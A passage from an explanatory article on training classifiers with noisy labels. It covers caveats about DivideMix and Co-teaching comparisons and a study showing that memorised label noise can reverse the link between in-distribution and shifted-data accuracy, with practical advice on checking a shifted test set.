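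The DivideMix results need some caution because the settings may not have suited the method. It was about 15 points worse than ordinary training even at 11% noise, which contradicts most published comparisons. The change in Co-teaching's rank is stronger evidence because that method worked normally in the other three rows. Before adopting a method, it therefore helps to check which classes the errors in one's own data go to and look for published results on errors with a similar pattern.

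### Accuracy on data that has shifted

A clean test set measures accuracy on the current target distribution. Across many models and datasets, networks with higher accuracy there also have higher accuracy after the data shifts, for instance to pictures from other regions. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line".

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels can reverse this pattern. They built a training set from satellite images of 30 kinds of object, in which the region of the world was correlated with the label. They added label noise with a probability of 50% and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted every training label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. Without label noise, the two accuracies rose together. They also found the reversal on coloured digits, where the colour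 was correlated with the label, but only at the higher noise levels.

Their explanation is that a network memorises wrong labels by using irrelevant details, such as the sofa behind a cat. The effects of many such details largely cancel out on familiar data, but they can add up when a shift changes many of the details in an unfavourable direction. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% wrong labels, more training data raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data, because a larger dataset also contained more wrong labels to fit.

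Sanyal and colleagues found that the reversal depended on a deliberately misleading clue in both image datasets. In the simulation, it also depended on the direction of the shift. Models that didn't fit all the noisy labels, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller network, still showed a positive link, though a weaker one than without noise.

Someone who expects the data to shift should verify a second test set from the new conditions, such as a few hundred pictures from another region, and compare the networks on both. If a remedy improves accuracy only on the original set, stopping training earlier takes little effort to try next.
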